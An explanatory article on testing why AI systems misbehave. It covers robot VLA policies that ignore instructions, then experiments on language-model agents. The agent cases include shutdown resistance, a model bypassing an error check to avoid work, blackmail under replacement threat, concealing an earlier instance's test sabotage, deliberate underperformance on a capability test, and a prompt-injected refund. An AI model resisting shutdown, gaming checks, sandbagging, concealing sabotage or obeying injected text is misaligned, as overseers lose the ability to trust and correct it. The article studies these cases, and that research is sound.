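Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs a short sequence of arm and gripper movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that already connects pictures with text, and train it further on robot demonstrations by behavioural cloning. They intend the instruction to determine the robot's task, and a tester can check whether it does by changing the text while keeping the scene the same.

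The three common ways to change a robot's instruction are to delete it, reword it, or replace it with an instruction for another task that is feasible in the same scene. A policy that uses the instruction properly should do equally well when it is reworded and switch tasks when it is replaced. If the instruction is deleted, the policy should fail in scenes that allow several tasks.

### Why training barely rewards reading

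Robot demonstrations often pair each scene with only one task or a few. *APT* (2026) derives a limit on how much a network can then gain from the instruction. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the expert's action:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains given the image v. I(a; ℓ | v) is how much the instruction adds to the prediction of the action a given the image, and it equals the gap between the best training loss without the instruction and the best loss with it. If every scene comes with a single instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a network can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss. If ten equally likely instructions share a scene, H(ℓ | v) is about 3.3 bits, and ignoring the instruction can raise the loss considerably.

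*APT* adds that a rule based on vision alone is simpler, which biases training towards it. The inequality shows only that such a rule can fit the training data almost as well as one that also uses the instruction, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular robot has learned it.

### Deleting the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the officially released versions of three VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each. They gave each model its normal inputs, then the images alone. The table shows the percentage of successful runs with and without the instruction.

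| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 → 83.2 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 68.2 |
| Object | 98.4 → 98.2 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 98.2 → 56.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 → 10.0 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 → 85.0 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 |
| Average | 97.1 → 69.1 | 94.2 → 18.5 | 96.9 → 51.7 |

The Goal suite is different because all ten of its tasks take place in one scene. A robot that always completed the same task, whichever one was requested, would succeed in 10 per cent of runs, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved. These two models therefore rely on the instruction in the Goal suite. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds almost as often without it. An average across suites, such as 69.1 per cent, hides this difference.

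High success without an instruction shows that the policy can select the task from the scene alone, but not what it would do if the instruction and the scene conflicted. A policy that follows every instruction it receives, and infers the task from the scene only when it receives none, would do just as well on this test.

A large drop in success is also ambiguous, because an empty instruction is unlike the inputs the policy was trained on. π0 succeeded in 18.5 per cent of runs without instructions, but it completed the scene's original task in 45.0 per cent of runs when the instruction named a different task. The two sets of scenes are not identical, but the comparison suggests that the empty instruction disrupted π0 in some runs where the scene alone would have been enough for it to succeed.

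### Rewording the instruction

A few months earlier, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had tested ten models under seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. Moving the camera lowered success by an average of 62 percentage points. Rewording the instruction lowered it by an average of 25 points, and only changing the background lowered it less. For OpenVLA-OFT, rewording lowered success by 15.6 points.

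Some rewordings were drastic, such as changing "the plate" to "the flat surface used for holding food". Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small loss: the models might understand language well, match a few keywords, or make little use of the instruction. Keyword matching seemed unlikely, since such rewordings remove the keywords. To decide between the other two, they deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite. They then changed the target object in both the instruction and the success criterion, for instance asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and recordings showed the robot still going for the original object. Rewording had little effect mostly because the models made little use of the instruction.

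Fei and colleagues report a significant loss from deleting instructions only in the Long suite, but the later study by Fang and colleagues found by far the largest loss in Goal. The later result is easier to explain, because a robot cannot tell from the Goal scene which of ten tasks to do.

Results in *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) indicate that a model can fail when asked for a different task even if it does not ignore its instructions entirely. On a related benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, the paper's π0.5 model succeeded in 95 per cent of runs with reworded instructions in both the Object and Goal suites. The scene may have been enough to identify the task in Object, but in Goal the model needed the text, so it must have understood most of the rewordings. When the instruction asked for a different task, its success rate fell to 10 per cent in Object and 17 per cent in Goal.

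The opposite combination also occurs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to disregard misleading visual cues. It succeeded in 81.6 per cent of ordinary LIBERO runs but only 2.9 per cent of those with reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT would look much better at following instructions than this policy if rewording were the only test.

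### Asking for another task in the same scene

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, around replaced instructions. It has 50 tasks in four suites. Each task pairs a familiar LIBERO scene with an instruction to do something feasible that the model rarely or never saw in that scene during its final training. The new target may be, for example, an object that used to be in the background or one that was absent from that training. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

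The researchers recorded two rates for both the new task and the old one. The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the right object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. The researchers call the old task's rates "biased" because they measure how often the robot does the task that used to go with the scene. The table gives averages over the four suites, in per cent.

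| Model | Touches new target | Completes new task | Touches old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

A robot can touch both objects in one run, so the two grounding rates may add up to more than 100 per cent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at a second laboratory, later repeated part of the test in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They measured 12.3 per cent success for π0.5 on three of the suites, compared with an average of 12.4 per cent in the original results.

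The "biased" figures rule out the possibility that the unfamiliar request merely disrupted π0.5's control of the arm. In that case the arm should have wandered or stopped, but it completed the wrong task in 60.9 per cent of runs. Maps of where π0.5 grasped over 50 trials fit this account. With the old instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the old target. With no instruction they still centred on it, and with a new instruction they were spread over both objects.

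Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from the scenes of one suite and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three main models rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent, and grounding rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent. For π0.5, success rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

Each of these experiments leaves open a question that another helps answer. Deleting the instruction shows that the scene can determine which task the robot does, but not that the scene would override an instruction. Replacing the instruction shows that the scene often does override it, but a robot might do the old task because it has never learned the new one. Removing the old task's target object shows that π0.5 could do the new task in many runs where it had been doing something else, and that the object's presence had been interfering. On its own, this result could mean only that the task is easier on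 an emptier table. Together with the fact that π0.5 had completed the old task in 56.9 per cent of runs in this suite, it is good evidence that the object had been drawing the robot away from the new task. Removing an unrelated object instead would show how much of the gain came from less clutter.

### Inability and neglect

A robot that fails a new instruction may have neglected the instruction or lacked the skill to carry it out. The grounding and success rates help to separate these explanations:

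success rate = grounding rate × share of grounded runs that succeed

With the old target present, π0.5 touched the right object in 39.3 per cent of runs in that suite and finished the task in 62 per cent of those. With the old target removed, the figures were 68.5 and 79 per cent. A low first figure, the grounding rate, points to a problem in choosing the target, while a low second figure points to a problem in handling it. This separation is only approximate, since removing the old target shouldn't have made the robot more skilful, yet the second figure rose. Perhaps the old target had also been distracting the robot after it touched the right object. A low grounding rate can also mean that the robot doesn't know what the object's name refers to or can't reach that part of the table.

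Fang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm distinguish the two more clearly. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative, then gave it each instruction ten times.

| Instruction | Tried the right task | Succeeded | Did the well-trained task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup on the right | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 | 1 | 8 |
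| Put only the apple on the tray | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Pick up the Fanta | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The three cups were identical, and the robot had practised on the middle one. It succeeded every time it tried for the cup on the right, but usually took the middle one. The apple task shows more clearly that the robot neglected its instruction. It had been trained well on putting the apple on the tray and then the banana, so it could do the first half, but in eight runs out of ten it did both halves when the instruction covered only the first. In the basket task, the robot went for the correct goal every time but failed in eight runs out of ten, so its trouble was with the movement. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, because the robot succeeded in two runs out of ten on both the apple and basket tasks.

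With ten trials per instruction, small differences mean little, but the difference between doing the wrong task in 0 trials and in 8 is hard to attribute to luck. To avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a failure to follow the instruction, testers can choose a new task that needs the same movements as the old one, or first check that the robot can do the new task in a scene with no competing task.

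### Following an instruction to the wrong place

A robot that moves differently when its instruction changes may still not be locating the object it was asked to fetch. Zhang and colleagues ran six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, keeping the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

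This result doesn't reveal whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, since both pointed there. The researchers therefore kept the scene and asked for a different object, one that had stood elsewhere in its own training scene. The arm now had three possible destinations:

- the place of the scene's original target, if the policy follows the scene
- the place where the requested object stood in its own training scene, if the instruction retrieves a memorised location
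- the place where the object stands now, if the policy finds the named object in the image

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved to the original target's location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved to where the requested object had been during training. The instruction clearly influenced the π models' movement, so they were relying on it, but in most runs they used it to select a location learned in training rather than to locate the object.

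Measuring only whether the movement changes would have suggested that the π models understood their instructions, while measuring only success would have grouped all six models together as failures. Neither test shows whether the network located the object but failed to use that information. *Encoded but Not in Control* examines this kind of failure from inside the model.

### A planted link between colour and camera view

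LIBERO's scenes acquired their misleading cues by accident, so testers have to guess what the cues are. Kim and colleagues deliberately built a misleading cue into the training data for a real robot arm, which learned to point at a cup and to place a die from 50 demonstrations per task. Every demonstration with a red target used the left camera view, and every one with a blue target used the right. In the test they reversed this pairing, so the robot had seen each colour, view and instruction before, but not in that combination.

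A standard VLA carried out the command in 29.7 per cent of trials. In 47.2 per cent, it acted on the target whose colour was associated with the camera view. For example, it picked the blue target when asked for the red one from the right-hand view. The remaining 23 per cent or so failed in some other way. In the 47.2 per cent, the model was plainly able to act on a cup or a die, so ignoring the instruction is a much better explanation for those trials than inability.

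A simulated version of the experiment includes a control for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a policy on five LIBERO tasks seen only from the left and five seen only from the right.

| Test view | Success at the commanded task |
|---|---|
| As in training | 68% |
| Unfamiliar view halfway between, pairing not reversed | 22% |
| Pairing reversed | 0% |

With the pairing reversed, the robot did a task from the group associated with the view in 73 per cent of runs, which is evidence that it relied on the planted cue. A fall in success alone would have proved little, because much of the fall also occurs with the halfway view, which is unfamiliar but does not belong to the other group of tasks.

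Training on additional images with varied views and backgrounds only reduced that figure to 69 per cent. Kim and colleagues then trained a policy to predict a compressed description of the next few moments, with most information about viewpoint and appearance removed. This policy followed the view in 5 per cent of the reversed simulated runs and in none of the real ones, and it carried out 80.2 per cent of the real commands. The same policy failed almost completely on reworded instructions, so removing one misleading cue had not taught it to understand language in general.

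### Taking away a camera

Robot arms often carry a second camera at the wrist, which gives a close view of whatever the gripper approaches. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success rates fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera and kept the wrist view, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of runs. VLAs thus need their cameras, unlike the driving planner that was given blank images.

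The instruction has little effect without a suitable image. *LA4VLA* (2026) kept the instructions, such as to move in one of two opposite directions, and either removed the image or replaced it with another from the same scene. Across 100 cases, opposite instructions no longer produced clearly different movements. Replacing the image is the better test because every image was a normal view of the scene and only its pairing with the instruction had changed.

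Removing a camera can also make a policy look more robust than it is. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to put a named object into a named container, and found that an object held near the wrist camera often diverted the policy. They compared this policy with a version that had no wrist camera. The figures are percentages.

| Measure | π0.5 with wrist camera | π0.5 without wrist camera |
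|---|---|---|
| Success on 50 ordinary cases | 42 | 26 |
| Takes the distracting object when asked for another | 68 | 12 |
| Takes that kind of object when asked for it | 88 | 48 |
| Lifts after closing on nothing | 82 | 88 |

Removing the camera greatly improved the result in the second row, but the other rows show that the robot had lost information it needed. The gap between the third and second rows roughly measures how much the instruction affects which object the robot chooses. That gap is 20 points with the camera and 36 without it, so the instruction probably did matter more once the camera was gone, though the robot was worse at its job.

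Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a score that needs no robot runs. They make two kinds of edit to each recorded situation: edits that should leave the action alone, such as a paraphrase or an object off to the side, and edits that should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different object. Let R be how much the policy's action moves after the first kind, relative to the size of the correct action, and S the share of the required change that it makes after the second kind, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score is

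GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the input has R = 0, which looks like perfect stability, but it also has S = 0, so its score is zero. Across 36 trained models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in tests aimed at these shortcuts, compared with 0.44 for stability alone and 0.31 for ordinary task success. Stability alone also ranked the robot without a wrist camera above the one with it.

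Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised success from 42 to 48 per cent but barely reduced how often the robot took the distracting object, from 68 to 66 per cent. When Liu and colleagues instead added more detailed descriptions, relabelled recordings of random and failed movements, and distractors in the wrist images, success rose to 84 per cent and the robot took the distracting object only 20 per cent of the time.

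### Amplifying what the instruction changes

Comparing a policy's actions with and without its instruction measures the instruction's effect on that decision. Fang and colleagues use the difference to correct the robot while it is running, a method they call counterfactual action guidance:

action = a(no instruction) + ω · [a(instruction) − a(no instruction)]

With ω = 1, this is the policy's ordinary action. A larger ω exaggerates whatever the instruction changed, so it has no effect if the instruction changed nothing. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with "pick up the cup on the right". The instruction therefore shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. At ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the arm still moves 4 cm to the left. It moves right only when ω is above 2.5.

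On LIBERO-CF, the method raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent and lowered its completion of the old ones from 60.9 to 43.5 per cent, so most of the runs it diverted from the old task did not complete the new one. When a separately trained vision-only network supplied the action for "no instruction", success at the new tasks rose to 21.7 per cent and completion of the old ones fell to 36.2 per cent. Fang and colleagues say that guidance cannot supply a skill the robot lacks. Kondoh and colleagues instead change the training, pairing correct movements with mismatched instructions as examples of what not to do. This raised success on changed tasks in the Goal suite from 17 to 46 per cent.

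Guidance can also amplify the wrong effect of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered π0.5's success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7 to 87.7 per cent. When they moved the alphabet soup, the robot reached it in 21 of 50 runs without guidance but only 5 of 50 with it. In most runs the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training.

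## Testing rival explanations of one troubling behaviour

People may disagree about whether a language-model agent's action was a mistake at all. When a robot arm takes the wrong cup, everyone agrees that it has made a mistake, and testers only have to find out which input led it there. A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run a program or send an email, and reading the results. It often writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, gives the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. A filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the agent was only trying to speed up the program, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring will probably find a way around the filter.

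Investigators list the possible causes of the behaviour, look for a change to the situation that would affect the behaviour differently depending on which cause is the real one, and run the agent many times with and without that change. They need many runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in identical situations.

### Interference with shutdown

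The best-known dispute of this kind concerns models that interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, run at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each model had a simple task to complete. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

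The models differed widely, and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, since developers normally use the system prompt for rules that should always apply.

A model might resist shutdown to preserve itself, or only because it cannot finish its task once it is off. It might also be unsure which of two conflicting instructions comes first, or think the shutdown message is part of a puzzle. A Google DeepMind team tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in versions of a similar situation, running each 1,000 times. The model was solving maths problems when it learned that its next step would shut it down before it could hand in its answers.

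| Version of the situation | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, stating that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, adding that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The team counted any delay as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run once the instruction set the priority, over 500 runs per version. Full compliance over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

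The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning had raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, which fits this conclusion. Palisade's clearer wording had reduced interference but not ended it, and the DeepMind team found that wording less effective than its own when it tried both. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the case among ten in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation.

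### Why a clear instruction does not settle the cause

Critics replied that a model may have a reason to avoid shutdown and still obey a clear enough order. If an instruction stops a behaviour, that shows the instruction can outweigh whatever was causing it, but does not show that ambiguity was the only cause.

A made-up calculation shows how much the DeepMind results leave open. Suppose a model resists whenever the combined pull of its unfinished task and of staying switched on exceeds the pull of the instruction to stop. For model A, the task has a pull of 4 and staying on has none. For model B, each has a pull of 2. A vague instruction has a pull of 3, and a clear one has a pull of 5.

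| Situation | Model A (task only) | Model B (task and survival) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown before the task is done, vague instruction | 4 > 3, resists | 4 > 3, resists |
| Shutdown before the task is done, clear instruction | 4 < 5, complies | 4 < 5, complies |
| Shutdown after the task is done, vague instruction | 0 < 3, complies | 2 < 3, complies |
| Task cancelled, model stays on, vague instruction | 4 > 3, resists | 2 < 3, complies |

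The first three situations correspond to the DeepMind experiments, and the two models behave identically in all three. They behave differently only in the fourth, which ends the task without ending the model.

The threat of replacement was a good edit because it raises the stakes for survival without changing the task. But the team combined it with the clear instruction, under which the model already complied every time, so any moderate effect would have been invisible. Compliance was 84 per cent under the vaguer instruction, so a drop could have shown there.

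The DeepMind team accepts that its results do not rule out self-preservation, but claims that this environment has too many confounds to provide evidence for it. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns more generally that investigations of a confounded environment often uncover the confounds but never the model's motives.

The two sides disagree partly about what would be worrying. A model can reason "I can't finish if I am switched off" without an innate wish to survive. The critics consider this reasoning dangerous because it applies to almost any goal, and they doubt developers can forbid each of its consequences in advance. The DeepMind side sees a large difference between a goal a user has just assigned, which a further instruction can limit, and a goal a model carries from one situation to the next.

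Later work has not resolved this. *SurvAIval* (2026) measured self-preservation in 15 models and found that clearer instructions reduced it "at most partly", so the perfect compliance in the DeepMind test does not carry over to every setting. It counts any act to prevent, delay or reverse a model's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, so a high rate is not by itself evidence of a survival motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two other studies of self-preservation and concluded that they cannot yet distinguish it from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design.

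### Turning explanations into predictions

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, tries to develop a method for such investigations. The researchers want to find out whether a model took a troubling action out of bad intent or for another reason, such as confusion. They also call this "model forensics". They built six environments in which models do something troubling, read the models' chains of thought to collect possible explanations, and tested these by editing the environment. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action in these cases, so the researchers look for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

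In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to add an automatic error check to a software library and then submit the change. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, and these blocked the submission. In 13 per cent of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

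If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If the model misunderstood the task, it should sometimes recommend leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. Both results support the first explanation, which the essay calls laziness.

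It was harder to test whether the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but it didn't. The model might still have known, and either recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. A failed prediction is therefore weaker evidence here than a successful one, unless the same test has already detected a model that was known to be hiding something.

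### The funding email

*Why did my model do that* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated case. The researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. In the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the largest client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities. Kimi added these concerns to the email in 65 per cent of runs, which the researchers count as whistleblowing, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

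The researchers used the chains of thought to list possible reasons for the behaviour: ethics, the law, protecting the investors, protecting the company, and knowing that no person would check the work. They then edited the files or the prompt to weaken one reason at a time.

| Edit | Runs with whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with unremarkable content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
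| Statement removed that the workflow is automated | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Country changed from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Prompt warns that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content had about twice the effect of the next most effective single-factor edit. The smaller differences may be due to chance. If each version had 100 runs, for instance, the difference between two rates near 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points. A drop of 30 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of 9 or 11 could be.

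The effect of changing the country depended on which other reasons for the behaviour were present. After the researchers had removed several of these, the change to Sweden lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent. When they also removed the cue that the email misrepresented the business, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent. Apparently either reason was enough on its own, as with the lamp and the bell under the "either" rule. This is a reason to vary many features together, as the twelve-factor study behind UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* does. The researchers also chose the edits themselves, whereas a system called CHIVE automates the editing of prompts.

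To compare these effects with the model's stated motives, the researchers required it to justify each change to the email. In runs where it blew the whistle, it cited investor protection 100 per cent of the time, legal compliance 97 per cent and ethics 84 per cent. So the motive it cited most was not the one whose removal had the largest effect. But counting mentions is a crude way to weigh motives, because the model could cite all of them at once. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matches the results of the edits.

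The edits do not yield a clean ranking either. The legal review's claim that investors face no risk may have left the model with plenty of reason to protect them, because the email still hid an important fact from people about to invest. Changing who receives the email had a much larger effect:

| Recipient | Runs with whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| Board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Possible buyer of the company | 56% |
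| Reporter | 29% |
| Licensing regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Changing the recipients from investors to landlords lowers the disclosure rate by 54 percentage points, compared with 30 points for removing the ethical content. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues infer that the model discloses mainly to protect recipients who have money at stake. The low rates for reporters and regulators are evidence against a general wish to expose the company. However, changing the recipient also changes what sort of email is appropriate, so this edit alters more than the recipient's financial stake. The ethical edit was incomplete, since the model still cited ethics in 26 per cent of its justifications afterwards. The results show that both the surveillance and the recipient influence disclosure, but they don't show which motive is stronger.

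### Stated reasons and their effects

Experiments can also test the reasons a model writes down. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models facing replacement blackmail an executive. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, cut each chain at a chosen sentence, and had the model regenerate the rest 100 times. When the new text diverged at that point, they could compare the final actions with those that followed the original sentence.

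Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept rewriting until the idea stayed away, and counted the attempts. They measured the effect of a sentence as

effect = D_KL[ p(action | idea absent from here on) ‖ p(action | sentence present) ]

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other type, and their effect was only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely actions, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

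Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that writing sentences about self-preservation does little to cause it. The threat of replacement stayed in the prompt throughout and could have influenced the model without appearing in the rewritten reasoning.

Another of their experiments shows that a cue can work in this way. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours answer B, and selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening part of each chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had evidently biased many small steps of the reasoning, and the bias remained in the text after the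 hint was removed.

The result also depends on how the investigator edits the reasoning. Sentences that Macar and colleagues wrote by hand to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The handwritten sentences understated the effect because they were unfamiliar to the model, which often ignored or corrected them. Unfamiliar edits can also cause the opposite error, as when a strange patch in an image exaggerates a policy's reliance on a signal.

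In a different case, stated reasons did have a clear effect. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 take a maths test and then report anything suspicious. Its files contained a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of R1, saying that the earlier instance had made the test too easy in order to prevent a proper assessment for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.4 per cent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer. In its chains of thought, R1 often reasoned that the same model ought to act consistently. Repeatedly rewriting its sentences about the earlier instance reduced concealment from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent, so this reasoning contributed to the behaviour but did not fully explain it.

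### Whether there is a stable motive

R1's apparent wish for consistency depends on small details of the note. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that*, one commenter pointed out that phrases such as "I hope you understand why I did this" work almost like a switch for it. The commenter, who credited the central idea to Anthropic's model Claude, argued that this sensitivity to context "is the finding", rather than noise around a hidden motive. On this view, an experiment can show which situations set off which pattern of reasoning, but there may be no further fact about what the model wants.

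*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concedes part of this, noting that one circuit in a model might produce an action while another represents it as wrong. The essay therefore uses "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. This makes the objection partly testable. A motive in this sense should predict what the model does in situations that the investigators did not use to infer it, and it fails if they have to redefine it after every change of wording. For example, the scores that Brown and Young fitted to maze agents predicted the agents' choices between new pairs of objects. Kimi's shortcuts pass a modest test of this kind, since they became rarer as the work got lighter.

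A second dispute in the same discussion is about edits that make a behaviour stop. R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately underperform on an arithmetic test whose documentation says that a model with a high score will not be deployed. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues thought R1 was reading this as an instruction to do badly. They removed the confusing parts without telling the model to do well, and first R1 and then o3 stopped underperforming. They wrote that confusion fully explained both cases.

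A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehaviour disappear, even in a model trained to misbehave. The earlier study had instead varied the consequences of a high score. In its further data, with 200 runs per version, o3 did not significantly underperform when the consequences had nothing to do with deployment or losing abilities. It did underperform under many prompts that never mentioned deployment as the user's aim, and confusion about that aim cannot easily explain this result. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues accepted that these results answered their specific objection and withdrew their strong wording about o3, but they still regarded their edits as evidence of confusion in their own environment.

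The researchers' edits were better than an arbitrary search because they had been designed for R1 and were applied to o3 without further adjustment. But the exchange shows why an investigator who wants to clear a model needs both an edit that stops the behaviour and a test that the rival explanation could have passed but failed.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

So far, the investigators changed the situation and started again. When a long run ends badly, it can be more useful to go back to one step, change it and let the agent continue from there. Just reading the record is less reliable. On the Who&When benchmark, the best language-model judges identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time.

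*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The third step does the damage, but the mistake is the decision in the second. To find the mistaken step, the method keeps all steps before step *k*, draws step *k* again from the same model, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times.

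Resampling one step also resamples every later step, so a harmless early step can seem important. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 60 per cent of runs. Resampling from either the lookup or the decision then prevents the refund 40 per cent of the time, while resampling from either of the last two steps never does. Shah's rule picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which in this example is the decision.

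The rule is less suitable when two steps cause a failure only together. Shah built an artificial case in which the total effect of the two steps is 1 − *q*² = 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong with probability *q* = 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing only the second step prevents the failure with probability 0.70. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and prevents the failure with probability 0.91. These effects add up to 1.61, more than the total of 0.91. Shapley values correctly split the total into 0.455 for each step, and the program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases like this one, in which the answer was known.

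Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace a step with a correction instead of redrawing it. A language model sees the failed step and feedback about the failure, and proposes three corrected versions. The step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success:

score(step *i*) = 1 if any of the 3 corrected runs succeeds, otherwise 0

Bonagiri and colleagues used this method to repair 555 of 1,299 failed runs in mathematics, programming and web research. This is useful for fixing agents, but a successful correction does not establish that the corrected step caused the failure, because a good enough correction late in a run might make up for a much earlier mistake. In the web tasks, the corrector also had the right answer for reference, and removing that answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one benchmark and 6 on another.

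### Luck between reruns

A changed step can also seem responsible when the rerun simply got lucky. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20 per cent of reruns from a certain point with nothing changed. An investigator changes an irrelevant step and tries five times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 0.67

The investigator would therefore blame an irrelevant step two times out of three. With three tries, the chance is still 49 per cent, so in a run with ten irrelevant steps the investigator would wrongly blame about five. The investigator can correct for this by rerunning the agent equally often without the change and comparing the two success rates.

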